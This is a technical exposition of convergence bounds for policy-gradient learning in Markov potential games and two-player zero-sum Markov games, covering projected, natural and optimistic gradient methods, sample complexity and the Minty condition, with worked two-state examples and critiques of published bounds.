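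This last game extends to any number of players and actions, and it shows that no general bound can grow more slowly than the sum of the action counts or the cube of the horizon. Let each player have an even number of actions, half of them "safe". Play starts in G, where everyone earns 1 per step, and stays there as long as all players choose safe actions. Otherwise it moves to B for ever. If q is the probability that all players choose safe actions, their common unnormalised value is

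V = 1/(1−γq).

Suppose that every player currently divides all its probability equally among its safe actions. Now let each player lower the probability of every safe action and raise the probability of every unsafe action at the same rate. There are A₁+…+Aₙ probabilities in G, so if the whole change has a speed of 1, each of them changes at the rate 1/√(A₁+…+Aₙ). Half of them belong to safe actions, so q falls at the rate √(A₁+…+Aₙ)/2. At q = 1, the second derivative of V with respect to q is 2γ²/(1−γ)³. The curvature in this direction is therefore at least

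γ²(A₁+…+Aₙ)/(2(1−γ)³).

The general bound is at most 2/γ² times this value, a factor close to 2 when γ is close to 1. The players in this example have identical interests, so restricting to potential games doesn't allow a better general constant either.

A better constant requires an assumption about the transitions. Suppose that under every profile, one step multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most κ. The first derivation then bounds the change in state visits by γD/(1−γκ) instead of γD/(1−γ). In the original two-state game, κ is 1/2, and the factor multiplying D falls from 9 to 1.64. If κ is bounded below 1, this factor remains bounded as γ approaches 1.

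## Gradient ascent in Markov potential games

In some Markov games, a single function, the potential, increases whenever any one player improves its own value. If all players take gradient steps at the same time, they are jointly performing gradient ascent on the potential, and its smoothness constant can be used to bound the number of steps needed to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### When the pseudo-gradient is a gradient

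A Markov potential game has a function Φ of the policy profile, called the potential, such that

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π)

for every player i, every profile π and every policy πᵢ′. Letting πᵢ′ approach πᵢ shows that Vᵢ and Φ have the same gradient with respect to player i's policy. The pseudo-gradient v is therefore the gradient of Φ, and simultaneous projected steps by all players amount to one step of projected gradient ascent on Φ. No player needs to know Φ. Conversely, if v is the gradient of some function, integrating along a line on which only player i's policy changes recovers the identity above.

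Published definitions of a Markov potential game differ in which starting states they cover. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, require the identity to hold from every starting state. Barakat and colleagues require it only under the game's initial distribution μ, which is enough for the bound below.

Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. We can obtain one by starting from a policy profile that maximizes Φ and replacing the players' policies one at a time with deterministic best responses. No replacement lowers Φ, so the final profile also maximizes Φ, and no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

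If all players have the same reward, their common value is a potential. Other examples are harder to find, because a potential for the one-shot game in each state isn't enough. Suppose player 1 earns 1 in state G, player 2 earns 1 in state B, and the next state is G exactly when the two actions match. Actions don't affect immediate rewards, so any constant is a potential for each one-shot game. But player 1 wants the actions to match and player 2 wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. Starting from any deterministic profile that ignores the state, they can take turns making profitable switches until they are back where they started. A potential would have to rise at every switch and still return to its original value, which is impossible, so the Markov game has no potential.

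Games with independent chains have a potential under a workable condition. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes a common function φ that changes by the same amount as rᵢ whenever player i's state and action change. The difference rᵢ − φ then depends only on the other players' states and actions. If each player's policy uses only that player's own state, player i cannot influence the others' states and actions, so the discounted sum of φ is a potential.

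Jordan and Kamgarpour state the result for policies that depend on every player's state, but it is false for such policies. Suppose each player's reward is the other's action, 0 or 1, and each player's state records its own last action. The condition holds with φ = 0. If player 2 copies player 1's last action, player 1 gains by switching from "always 0" to "always 1". Player 2 then switches to "always 0", player 1 returns to "always 0", and player 2 returns to copying. None of these last three switches changes the value of the player who makes it. A potential would therefore have to rise at the first switch and stay constant over the other three, which is impossible because the players end with the policies they started with.

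### From increases in the potential to a Nash gap

Let β be the smoothness constant of Φ and R = Φ_max − Φ_min its range. The players use the step size η = 1/β, and Δₜ = πₜ₊₁ − πₜ is the change in their policies at iteration t. The proof of the bound has four steps.

1. **Each move raises the potential.** Since πₜ₊₁ is the nearest feasible point to πₜ + η∇Φ(πₜ), the geometry of projection gives ⟨∇Φ(πₜ), Δₜ⟩ ≥ β‖Δₜ‖². By smoothness, the actual increase falls short of this linear prediction by at most (β/2)‖Δₜ‖². Hence Φ(πₜ₊₁) − Φ(πₜ) ≥ (β/2)‖Δₜ‖².

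2. **Most moves must be short.** The increases add up to at most R, so the average of ‖Δₜ‖² over T steps is at most 2R/(βT).

3. **After a short move, the gradient predicts little gain.** For any profile x, projection also gives ⟨∇Φ(πₜ), x − πₜ₊₁⟩ ≤ β‖Δₜ‖·‖x − πₜ₊₁‖. The gradient changes by at most β‖Δₜ‖ during the move, so at the new profile ⟨∇Φ(πₜ₊₁), x − πₜ₊₁⟩ ≤ 2β‖Δₜ‖·‖x − πₜ₊₁‖. If x changes only one player's policy, the last distance is at most √(2S).

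4. **Gradient domination turns predicted gains into actual ones.** With the mismatch coefficient C, gap(πₜ₊₁) ≤ 2√(2S)·Cβ‖Δₜ‖.

Squaring the last inequality and averaging over the steps shows that the mean squared gap is at most 16SC²βR/T. It is therefore at most ε² once

T ≥ 16SC²βR/ε².

The average gap is then at most ε, so at least one iterate is an ε-Nash equilibrium. We can remove the explicit S by using the straight-line argument from hidden concavity in steps 3 and 4. This replaces SC² with M², where M is the largest value of 1/d(s) over all states and profiles. But M is at least S, because the S values of d(s) sum to 1 and the smallest is therefore at most 1/S.

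Barakat and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for potential games with general utilities. Their condition is

T ≥ 32C²βR/((1−γ)²ε²).

The proof follows the same four steps but contains two slips. It takes the diameter of a player's policy set to be 2, which is correct only for S ≤ 2, and it adds a factor of 1/(1−γ) to gradient domination that isn't in the paper's own inequality. These slips work in opposite directions, so the stated number of steps is still sufficient whenever S ≤ 2/(1−γ)², which is 200 states at γ = 0.9.

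The bound depends on the number of players through β, which grows with A₁+…+Aₙ, and sometimes through R. With a common reward, R is at most 1/(1−γ). In general it can reach n/(1−γ), because moving from one profile to another can take n unilateral changes. For example, if n players work on unrelated tasks, the sum of their values is a potential with a range of up to n/(1−γ). The bound is then quadratic in n, even though the players don't interact. The linear growth that Zhang, Ren and Li report in *Gradient play in stochastic games* holds when the range of the potential is fixed.

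### The average iterate and the last one

The theorem bounds the average gap over all iterates, not the gap of the last one. The gap can rise even though the potential never falls. In the two-state game, suppose both players start by playing C in G with probability 0.01 and use the step size 1/720 for normalised values. The normalised gap starts at 0.002 and stays below 0.01 for about 10,500 steps. It then exceeds 0.01 for about 17,000 steps before the players reach (1,1). After 20,000 steps, the players are therefore further from equilibrium than they were at the start.

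The sum of all ‖Δₜ‖² is finite, so the moves shrink to zero, and the gap does too. The argument gives no rate for this last-iterate convergence. It limits how many iterates can have a gap above ε, but not when they occur. Zhang, Ren and Li point out that if players stop at a uniformly random step and the mean squared gap is at most ε², the chosen profile has a gap of at most √3·ε with probability at least 2/3.

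Gradient domination gives a stronger result for a single decision-maker, whose gap is the distance δ between its current value and the maximum. Each step reduces δ by at least kδ², for some constant k. Then 1/δ grows by about k per step, so δ falls below ε after about 1/(kε) steps. This argument doesn't work for several players, because a profile can have almost no Nash gap and still be far below the maximum of Φ, as at the start of the run above.

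### The two-state game

Suppose the players start at (0.5, 0.5) and want a normalised gap of at most 0.01. On this scale C = 2.64, R = 0.564 and β = 720, so the theorem of Barakat and colleagues requires

32 · 2.64² · 720 · 0.564 / (0.1² · 0.01²) ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁰ steps.

The actual run is easy to follow, because p₁ and p₂ remain equal. Call their common value p. The derivative of the normalised potential with respect to one player's probability is 0.45p/(1.45 − 0.9p²)². A projected step moves that probability by half of η times the derivative, because the probability of D must fall by the same amount. With η = 1/720, p therefore grows by p/(3200(1.45 − 0.9p²)²) per step. If we treat the steps as continuous, the number needed to reach p = 1 is

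3200 · ∫ (1.45 − 0.9p²)²/p dp ≈ 3200 · 0.668 ≈ 2,140,

with the integral running from 0.5 to 1. The gap falls below 0.01 at p = 0.993, about seven steps before the end.

| Estimate for the two-state game | Steps |
|---|---|
| Barakat and colleagues, with β = 720 | 9.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bound derived above | 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Actual run, step size 1/720 | about 2,140 |
| Actual run, step size 1/5.61 | 18 |

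The first and third rows differ by a factor of 100 because of the unnecessary 1/(1−γ)². The rest of the discrepancy arises because the proof guarantees so little progress per step. As long as the gap exceeds 0.01, each step is guaranteed to raise the potential by only ε²/(16SC²β), or 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first step actually raises it by 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 50,000 times as much.

A factor of 84 arises because the starting gap is 0.092, not 0.01, and the guaranteed increase depends on the square of the gap. Another factor of about 300 comes from steps 3 and 4 of the proof, which guarantee only that the projected gradient has length at least 0.0087 when the gap is 0.092. Its actual length is 0.150. The remaining factor of 2 arises because step 1 keeps only half of the linear prediction. The gradient also grows as the players approach (1,1), where it is ten times as long as at the start, and it still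 points towards C when they arrive. They therefore reach the equilibrium exactly instead of slowing down near it.

The last row uses the game's true smoothness constant, 5.61, instead of the general bound of 720.

### Natural gradients and mirror descent

A player's gradient in state s contains the factor d(s), so projected gradient steps change behaviour slowly in states that play rarely visits. Ding and colleagues drop this factor. In every state, their players move πᵢ(·|s) in the direction of the Q-values and project the result onto the simplex. With exact Q-values, the method needs O(1/ε²) iterations, with no explicit dependence on the number of states S. The bound can still depend on S implicitly through their measure of exploration difficulty, the largest ratio of state visits to a reference distribution. Even for the best reference distribution, this ratio can be almost S.

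The natural policy gradient also removes d(s), and replaces the projection by a multiplicative update:

πᵢ′(a|s) ∝ πᵢ(a|s) · exp( η advᵢ(s,a)/(1−γ) ).

It is an example of mirror descent, in which a player maximises the predicted gain minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. Here the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. This penalty limits how much probability moves in total, so the number of actions matters less than under Euclidean distance.

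In the two-state game, natural gradient ascent from (0.5, 0.5) with step size η = (1−γ)² reduces the gap to 0.01 in about 54 steps. The players approach (1,1) geometrically but never reach it. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) quotes a convergence guarantee for this step size with a single player, so the 54 steps illustrate the method's speed but are not an instance of a multi-player theorem.

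Multiplicative updates are slow to raise the probability of a good action when that probability is tiny, and ordinary gradient steps on softmax parameters are even slower. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* that under softmax the gradient is zero at every deterministic profile, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium. Their bounds for both methods therefore depend on a number c, the smallest probability that a player gives to its currently best actions in any state during the run, and c can be extremely small. The bounds also assume that stationary points are isolated, so they don't apply to the two-state game, where changing the players' policies in state B makes no difference.

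Adding a log barrier, a term that penalises probabilities close to zero, removes both c and the assumption. The table gives the bounds in the common form that Zhang, Mei and colleagues use, for unnormalised values and exact gradients. It leaves out constants and the range of the potential's one-step rewards. The first row also stands for the result of Leonardos and colleagues.

| Method | Iterations |
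|---|---|
| Projected gradient | (A₁+…+Aₙ) M² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Softmax gradient | n A_max M² / ((1−γ)⁴c²ε²) |
| Natural gradient | n M / ((1−γ)³cε²) |
| Softmax gradient with log barrier | n A_max² M² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Natural gradient with log barrier | n A_max M² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |

All five bounds grow as 1/ε², while the corresponding single-player bounds for the softmax gradient and the natural gradient grow as 1/ε. According to Etesami's review, Sun and colleagues recover O(1/ε) for natural gradients under a condition on the suboptimality gap, the margin between a player's best action and its next best. Alatur, Barakat and He use KL-based mirror descent to obtain a better dependence on the number of players. Fox and colleagues prove that the last iterate of the natural gradient method converges, but do not give a rate.

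### Estimating gradients from play

Without a model of the game, players must estimate their gradients from sampled play. In Barakat and colleagues' estimator for ordinary rewards, the players hold their policies fixed and play for H steps from an initial state drawn from μ. Each time player i takes action a in state s, it adds up its discounted rewards from that step onwards, divides the sum by πᵢ(a|s), as in the algorithms for independent chains, and adds the result to its estimate for that state and action. As H grows, the estimate's expected value approaches the exact gradient entry, d(s)Qᵢ(s,a)/(1−γ). Discounting makes later rewards small, so an H of order log(1/ε)/(1−γ) is enough.

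The estimator fails for actions that a player never takes. Suppose player 1 always plays D in the two-state game while player 2 always plays C. Player 1's Q-value in G is 4.41 for C and 3.79 for D, so ascent on the exact gradient would move player 1 towards C. But player 1 never plays C in the sampled trajectories, so the estimated gradient entry for C is always zero, and ascent on the estimate keeps player 1 at D.

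Players must therefore keep exploring. A common method is to mix a small weight δ of the uniform distribution into every policy, so that each action has probability at least δ/Aᵢ. This mixing shifts the final policies away from equilibrium by an amount proportional to δ, so δ has to shrink in proportion to ε.

A smaller floor makes the estimates noisier. An action with probability p contributes a term of size 1/p on a fraction p of visits, so the variance is of order 1/p. At the floor, the variance is of order 1/δ, or 1/ε. Averaging over m trajectories divides the variance by m. An estimation error of order ε requires a variance of order ε², so m must be of order ε⁻³. With ε⁻² iterations, the total is ε⁻⁵ samples, which is the on-policy bound of Barakat and colleagues. The bound applies to the expected gap of a uniformly random iterate.

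A simulator that can start from any state with any action removes the need for forced exploration. Player i can estimate Qᵢ(s,a) by starting trajectories from state s with action a, without dividing by a small probability. The variance then stays bounded, so ε⁻² trajectories per estimate are enough, and the total falls to ε⁻⁴. This rate does not include the number of starting points needed to cover every state and every action of each player, which is S(A₁+…+Aₙ).

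| Source | How players obtain samples | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Trajectories under current policies | ε⁻⁶ |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | One long trajectory per policy profile | ε⁻⁶ |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled play, linear function approximation | ε⁻⁵ |
| Barakat and colleagues | Trajectories under current policies | ε⁻⁵ |
| Barakat and colleagues | Simulator | ε⁻⁴ |

Zhang, Ren and Li use a different estimator, in which each player counts transitions and rewards along one long trajectory, builds an estimated model of the decision process it faces, and calculates its Q-values from that model. This needs ε⁻⁴ steps per gradient estimate instead of ε⁻³. The proof relies on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which does not exploit the low variance of rare-event counts. The resulting bound on the error in an estimated transition probability is of order 1/(δ√N) after N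 steps, so guaranteeing an error of ε requires N of order 1/(δ²ε²).

Their constants are enormous. For two players with two actions each, two states, γ = 0.9 and a normalised gap of 0.01, the formula gives at least 10²⁰ steps per gradient estimate, even with the most favourable values of all other quantities. The theorem also assumes that after some fixed number of steps, every state has at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the policies and wherever play starts. The two-state game violates this assumption because play never leaves G when both players always choose C. Barakat and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a new initial state for every trajectory.

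For comparison, Zhang, Ren and Li cite a bound of order S·A₁A₂⋯Aₙ/((1−γ)³ε²) for a central learner that chooses joint actions. This bound has a much better dependence on ε, partly because the central learner can reuse old data. An independent player has to collect new samples for every estimate, because the transition probabilities it faces change whenever the others change their policies. The disadvantage of the central learner is that its bound grows with the product of the players' action counts.

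### Games that almost have a potential

An exact potential rarely survives small changes to the rewards. A Markov α-potential game requires only an approximate one, a function Ψ such that

| [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)] − [Ψ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(π)] | ≤ α

for every change of a single player's policy. Suppose player 2 in the two-state game pays 0.001 each time it plays C in G. The old shared value is no longer an exact potential, but it satisfies the condition with α = 0.0091 for unnormalised values, because the discounted cost can change by at most 0.001 · 0.909/(1−γ).

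A maximum of Ψ is an α-Nash equilibrium, because no unilateral change raises Ψ and the resulting change in a player's value differs from the change in Ψ by at most α. Simultaneous learning is harder to analyse. In each round, the total improvement in the n players' values may differ from the increase in Ψ by up to nα. These differences can add up to Tnα over T rounds, so an argument that bounds the total increase in Ψ leaves an error that more steps don't remove.

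Etesami proves bounds of this kind for natural gradient steps with a floor under every action probability. The players keep their policies fixed during an episode, which lasts until they have visited every state a set number of times, and then update from their own observed costs. Let ν be the largest change in the next-state distribution, in total variation, that one player can cause by switching actions, and let L = γν/(1−γ). If the estimates are unbiased, the average gap over T episodes is, with high probability and up to a universal constant, at most

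K·T^(−1/4) + √n A_max^(1/3) (1+L)^(2/3) α^(1/6)/(1−γ) + L(1+L)/(1−γ).

K depends on n, A_max, L, γ, α and the logarithm of the permitted failure probability. Values are unnormalised, so no gap can exceed 1/(1−γ).

The bound contains no mismatch coefficient, which Etesami presents as a major advantage, since that coefficient can grow with the number of states. The last term takes its place. The proof replaces the best response's state visits with the current ones and adds the largest possible error, instead of multiplying by a ratio of visits. If we take the universal constant to be 1, the last term exceeds the largest possible gap once L is above 0.62. At γ = 0.9, this happens when a single player can shift the next-state distribution by about 7%. In the two-state game, one player can shift it completely, and the term is 900, although no gap can exceed 10.

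The α term is also large. It is 8.1 for two players with two actions each, γ = 0.9, α = 0.0091 and actions that don't affect transitions. An equilibrium with a gap of at most 0.0091 exists in this case, so the error comes from the analysis, not the game. Etesami obtains bounds in which α appears only as an added term when Ψ is the discounted sum of a common one-step function.

The rate T^(−1/4) holds only for fixed α, because K grows without limit as α approaches zero. An exact potential game is an α-potential game for every α > 0, so we can choose α = 1/T, but the part of the bound that vanishes then falls only as T^(−1/6). For players who update after every step rather than in episodes, Etesami proves a rate of T^(−2/15), again with terms that don't vanish. T^(−2/15) falls to 0.01 only after 10¹⁵ steps.

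Approximate potentials also arise when players can't observe the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour let each player base its policy on its last m observations and actions, in games where each player's state evolves independently. They assume that the effect of older information on a player's beliefs decays exponentially. Treating these short histories as states gives a Markov game with an approximate potential, and its approximate equilibria are also approximate equilibria of the original game. The number of histories grows exponentially with m, but m needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. The resulting complexity is quasi-polynomial and does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

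### Which equilibrium the players reach

None of these bounds determines which equilibrium the players approach. In the variant of the two-state game where G can persist after both choose D, players who start with low probabilities of C end at the poor equilibrium (0,0).

Zhang, Ren and Li show that strict equilibria, at which every unilateral change makes the player worse off, are exactly the strict local maxima of a non-constant potential. They also show that fully mixed equilibria, in which every player gives every action positive probability, are saddle points. For example, suppose two players in a one-shot game each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same of two actions, and 0 otherwise. If they choose the first action with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, their expected reward is ½ + 2xy. At x = y = 0, neither player can change the reward alone, but it rises if both shift probability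 toward the same action. Gradient steps that start slightly off this equilibrium can therefore move away from it to one of the two strict equilibria, where the reward is 1. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria that are neither strict nor fully mixed, such as (0,0) in the two-state game.

Strict equilibria can differ in value. Zhang, Ren and Li simulate a game in which two players repeatedly choose between two networks and occasionally end up on the wrong one. Each earns 2 when both are on the first network, 1 when both are on the second, and nothing when they are apart. The game has 13 strict equilibria. Exact gradient play from random starting points reached different ones, with different total rewards, and the Nash gap went to zero in every run.

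## Optimistic gradient methods and the Minty condition

When players have opposed interests, their simultaneous gradient steps can circle an equilibrium without approaching it, because the steps do not all climb one function as they do in a potential game. Extragradient and optimistic steps correct this in matrix games. The standard proof assumes the Minty condition, which even very small Markov games violate. A version of the condition weighted by state visits holds in every two-player zero-sum Markov game, and it gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps when one player controls the transitions.

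### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2, so that the equilibrium is x = y = 0. Player 1, who wants the coins to match, has the value ½ + 2xy, and player 2 has the value ½ − 2xy. Away from the boundary, simultaneous projected steps of size η give

x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx.

The move (ηy, −ηx) is perpendicular to (x, y), so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

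In a matrix game, the players can still recover the equilibrium by averaging their strategies over the run. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this relies on convexity, which Markov games lack. They also cite Condon's result that players who both switch to exact best responses in every round can cycle, even in games where only one player acts in each state.

The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point z′, and applies them from the original point z:

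z′ = Proj( z − ηF(z) ), z ← Proj( z − ηF(z′) ).

In matching pennies, the trial point lies further around the circle, where the gradients point slightly inwards as seen from the original point. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η < 1.

Each extragradient step needs two gradients. The optimistic gradient method, also called past extragradient, needs only one new gradient because it reuses the one from the previous trial point:

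z′ₜ = Proj( zₜ − ηF(z′ₜ₋₁) ), zₜ₊₁ = Proj( zₜ − ηF(z′ₜ) ).

Away from the boundary, the trial points then move by −η[2F(z′ₜ) − F(z′ₜ₋₁)], so the players extrapolate the latest change in the gradient one step ahead. The table compares the three methods in matching pennies at η = 0.1.

| Method | New gradients per step | Distance from equilibrium | Steps for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | Grows 0.50% per step | 463 |
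| Extragradient | 2 | Shrinks 0.50% per step | 463 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | Shrinks 0.51% per step | 454 |

For monotone problems in general, Greenberg and Loizou (2026), in *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L_0, L_1)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities*, list the standard requirements as η < 1/L for extragradient and η < 1/(2L) for the optimistic method. Over T steps, the averaged iterate's error then falls as 1/T and the last iterate's as 1/√T.

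### A bound under the Minty condition

The Minty condition asks for one point z* with ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 at every feasible z. It is weaker than monotonicity, and it is enough for a bound of order 1/ε². Let D be the diameter of the feasible set and δₜ = ‖zₜ − z′ₜ‖ the length of the trial step. For extragradient steps, the geometry of projection and the Lipschitz constant of F give

‖zₜ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z′ₜ), z′ₜ − z*⟩ − (1 − η²L²)δₜ².

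Under the Minty condition the inner product is nonnegative, so we can drop it. The distance to z* then never grows, and the squares δₜ² add up to at most D²/(1 − η²L²). The corresponding inequality for plain gradient steps ends in a positive term, and this term drives the players outwards in matching pennies.

Most trial steps must therefore be short. As in potential games, a short step means that the gradient predicts little gain:

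⟨F(z′ₜ), z′ₜ − z⟩ ≤ (1/η + L)·D·δₜ for every feasible z.

With η = 1/(2L), at least one trial point has a predicted gain of at most ε once

T ≥ 12L²D⁴/ε².

By gradient domination, the Nash gap in a Markov game would then be at most Cε, where C is the mismatch coefficient. The argument does not require a potential function or policy averaging.

Chen and Li (2023), in *Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Nash Equilibria in General-sum Stochastic Games*, study players who observe only the state and their own rewards. In their algorithm, an inner loop uses a one-gradient version of extragradient to solve a strongly monotone approximation of the problem, and an outer loop updates the approximation. They prove convergence under the same Minty condition, but leave open which Markov games satisfy it.

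### The ratio game

Daskalakis and colleagues show that it fails in an example of von Neumann's ratio game. This is a zero-sum game with one state, in which player 1 pays player 2 at every step until play stops. If R contains the payments and S the stopping probabilities, the expected total payment under mixed strategies x and y is xᵀRy / xᵀSy. The example has two parameters δ and s between 0 and 1:

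| Player 1's action | Payment if player 2 plays first action | Payment if player 2 plays second action | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | δ | s |
| Second | −δ | 0 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their first actions. The expected total payment is

V = [ δ(p − q) − pq ] / [ 1 − (1−s)p ].

Raising q always lowers V, so player 2 should always play its second action. Player 1 should then also play its second action, so p = q = 0 is the only equilibrium. It is also the only candidate for z*, because any point that satisfies the Minty condition solves the variational inequality, and by gradient domination every solution here is an equilibrium.

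The inner product in the Minty condition is p·∂V/∂p − q·∂V/∂q. At p = q = 1 it equals

[ 2δs − (1−s) ] / s².

For s = δ = 0.1 this is −88. Player 2's gradient contributes +11, towards the equilibrium, but player 1's contributes −99, away from it.

The inner product is negative at some profile exactly when δ < (1−s)/(2s). Daskalakis and colleagues include this restriction. Anagnostides and colleagues omit it when they restate the example, but without it the Minty condition can hold, for example at s = 0.9 and δ = 0.5.

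The Minty condition can fail even with a single player, as in the earlier two-room example if staying in the first room earns 0.5 per step. In the second room, "take" still earns 1 per step and "wait" earns nothing. Play starts in either room with equal probability, γ = 0.9, and the player's current policy is to stay in the first room and wait in the second. The best policy is to leave the first room and take in the second. Under the current policy, leaving has an advantage of −5, because the player would then wait and earn nothing, and taking has an advantage of 1. The player spends half its time in each room, so the normalised inner product is 0.5·(−5) + 0.5·1 = −2.

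Gradient methods can still converge. In the ratio game above, even plain gradient steps reach the equilibrium, because q falls to zero whatever player 1 does, and then p does too. Daskalakis and colleagues observed that extragradient also converged in this game from p = q = 1. It converged, with oscillations, in a randomly generated ratio game where the inner product is negative at profiles arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. They pose as an open problem whether extragradient with a constant step size always converges in ratio games.

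### Weighting the operator by state visits

The value −88 is misleading because it adds up predicted changes, not actual ones. At p = q = 1, the gradient implies that player 1 would lose 99 by switching to its second action, but the actual loss is 9.9. Play visits the state ten times on average before the switch and once after it, and the gradient uses the number from before the switch. Player 2's switch doesn't affect the number of visits, so its predicted gain of 11 is exact. The actual changes add up to 11 − 9.9 = 1.1, which has the right sign.

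The performance difference lemma makes the same correction in any Markov game. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s before play stops, which is d(s)/(1−γ) under discounting, and let Nᵢ′(s) be the number after player i alone switches from πᵢ to πᵢ*. Then

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) = Σₛ Nᵢ′(s)/N(s) · ⟨gradient in state s, πᵢ*(·|s) − πᵢ(·|s)⟩.

If we multiply each player's gradient in each state by Nᵢ′(s)/N(s), the inner product in the Minty condition becomes the sum of the players' actual gains from switching to π*. In a two-player zero-sum game, this sum is never negative when π* is an equilibrium, because each equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least that player's value of the game, and the two values sum to zero, as do the players' current payoffs.

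The weighted condition therefore holds in every two-player zero-sum Markov game. But an algorithm can't apply the weights directly, because Nᵢ′(s) depends on the unknown policy πᵢ* and, in general, on the opponents' current policies.

A single controller removes this obstacle. If player i is not the controller, its switch leaves the visits unchanged and its weights equal 1. If player i is the controller, the visits depend on its policy alone, and the weight splits into two factors:

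Nᵢ′(s)/N(s) = N*(s) · 1/N(s),

where N*(s) is the number of visits under the controller's equilibrium policy. The factor 1/N(s) depends only on current play, so the controller can use it. The factor N*(s) is an unknown constant that appears only in the proof.

Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a generalised Minty condition. Suppose the feasible set is a product of m convex blocks, and let Fᵣ and zᵣ be the parts of F and z in block r. The condition requires a point z*, functions aᵣ and constants wᵣ such that

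Σᵣ wᵣ aᵣ(z) ⟨Fᵣ(z), zᵣ − zᵣ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z.

All aᵣ and wᵣ must lie between two positive bounds ℓ and h, and each aᵣ must be α-Lipschitz. The constants wᵣ may depend on z* but not on z. A Markov game has one block for each player and state.

Their algorithm takes optimistic steps with aᵣFᵣ in place of Fᵣ. For the controller, this means dividing the gradient N(s)Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) by N(s), so it moves in the direction of its Q-values, as players do in Ding and colleagues' method for potential games. The other players follow their ordinary gradients. Anagnostides and colleagues have the controller estimate its state visits, but it wouldn't need to if it estimated its Q-values directly.

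### The bound for a single controller

The convergence theorem follows the proof under the ordinary Minty condition, but treats each block separately and multiplies its inequality by wᵣ before adding. Let B be the largest length of any Fᵣ and D_max the largest diameter of a block. If

η ≤ ¼ √( ℓ / (h³L² + hB²α²m) ) and T ≥ 2D²h/(ℓε²),

then some iterate z satisfies, for every feasible z̃,

⟨F(z), z − z̃⟩ ≤ 2m ( D_max/(ηℓ) + hB/ℓ ) ε.

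Here ε bounds the length of a step. It is not itself the accuracy, and the factor in front of it can be huge.

For Markov games with a single controller, gradient domination converts this into an ε-Nash equilibrium. The number of steps is 1/ε² times a polynomial in n, A₁+…+Aₙ, S, 1/ζ, 1/μ_min and a mismatch coefficient, where ζ is the smallest stopping probability and μ_min is the smallest initial probability of any state. (The published formula uses the largest initial probability, but the proof needs the smallest.) The table shows the quantities used to build the polynomial, for unnormalised values and rewards between −1 and 1. The example has two players, two states, two actions per player, ζ = 0.1 and a uniform initial distribution.

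| Quantity | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | nS | 4 |
| D² | 2nS | 8 |
| h | max(1/ζ, 1/μ_min) | 10 |
| ℓ | min(ζ, μ_min) | 0.1 |
| L | 4√(A₁²+…+Aₙ²)/ζ³ | 11,314 |
| B | √A_max/ζ² | 141 |
| α | √(S(A₁+…+Aₙ))/(ζ²μ_min²) | 1,131 |

The value of L is too small for some games with many players. Doubling the constant derived earlier, to account for the wider range of rewards, gives 2(A₁+…+Aₙ)/ζ³, which is always large enough and keeps the bound polynomial.

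In the example, the step size must be below 7.4 × 10⁻⁸, and a normalised gap of 0.01 requires more than 10²⁵ steps. With μ_min fixed, the bound grows as the sixteenth power of the horizon 1/ζ, whereas the bound for potential games grows as the sixth power. Part of this is avoidable, because the terms with α come from bounding the changes in N(s) and in the gradient separately. The controller's weighted gradient is a vector of Q-values, so we can bound its Lipschitz constant directly.

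For two-player zero-sum games, a change of variables does much better. In the mixed variables introduced earlier, the controller's occupancy measure and the opponent's policy, the normalised value is linear in each variable. The operator is then monotone, so the ordinary Minty condition holds without weights. Its Lipschitz constant is at most √(A₁A₂) for rewards between −1 and 1, and D² is at most 2(S+1). Each player's predicted gain is its actual gain, so the extragradient bound becomes

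T ≥ 48·A₁A₂(S+1)²/ε²

for a normalised gap of ε. In the example this is about 17 million steps, and the horizon doesn't appear at all. The cost is that the controller must know the transition probabilities in order to project onto its set of occupancy measures.

When players estimate gradients from sampled play, they also need to explore. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if each player mixes random actions into its policy with weight κ, the accuracy worsens by order √κ. To keep the 1/ε² rate, κ must be of order ε². This is smaller than the order-ε weight used in potential games, so rare actions are played less often and gradient estimates are noisier.

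### Equilibrium collapse

With more than two players, the sum of the players' gains from each switching alone to their equilibrium policy can be negative. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore relax the requirement that this sum be nonnegative. They require only that for every sequence of profiles π¹, …, πᵀ, there is some π* for which the sum of Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ), over all players and all profiles in the sequence, is nonnegative. This condition is enough for their convergence proof, and they try to derive it from a property called equilibrium collapse.

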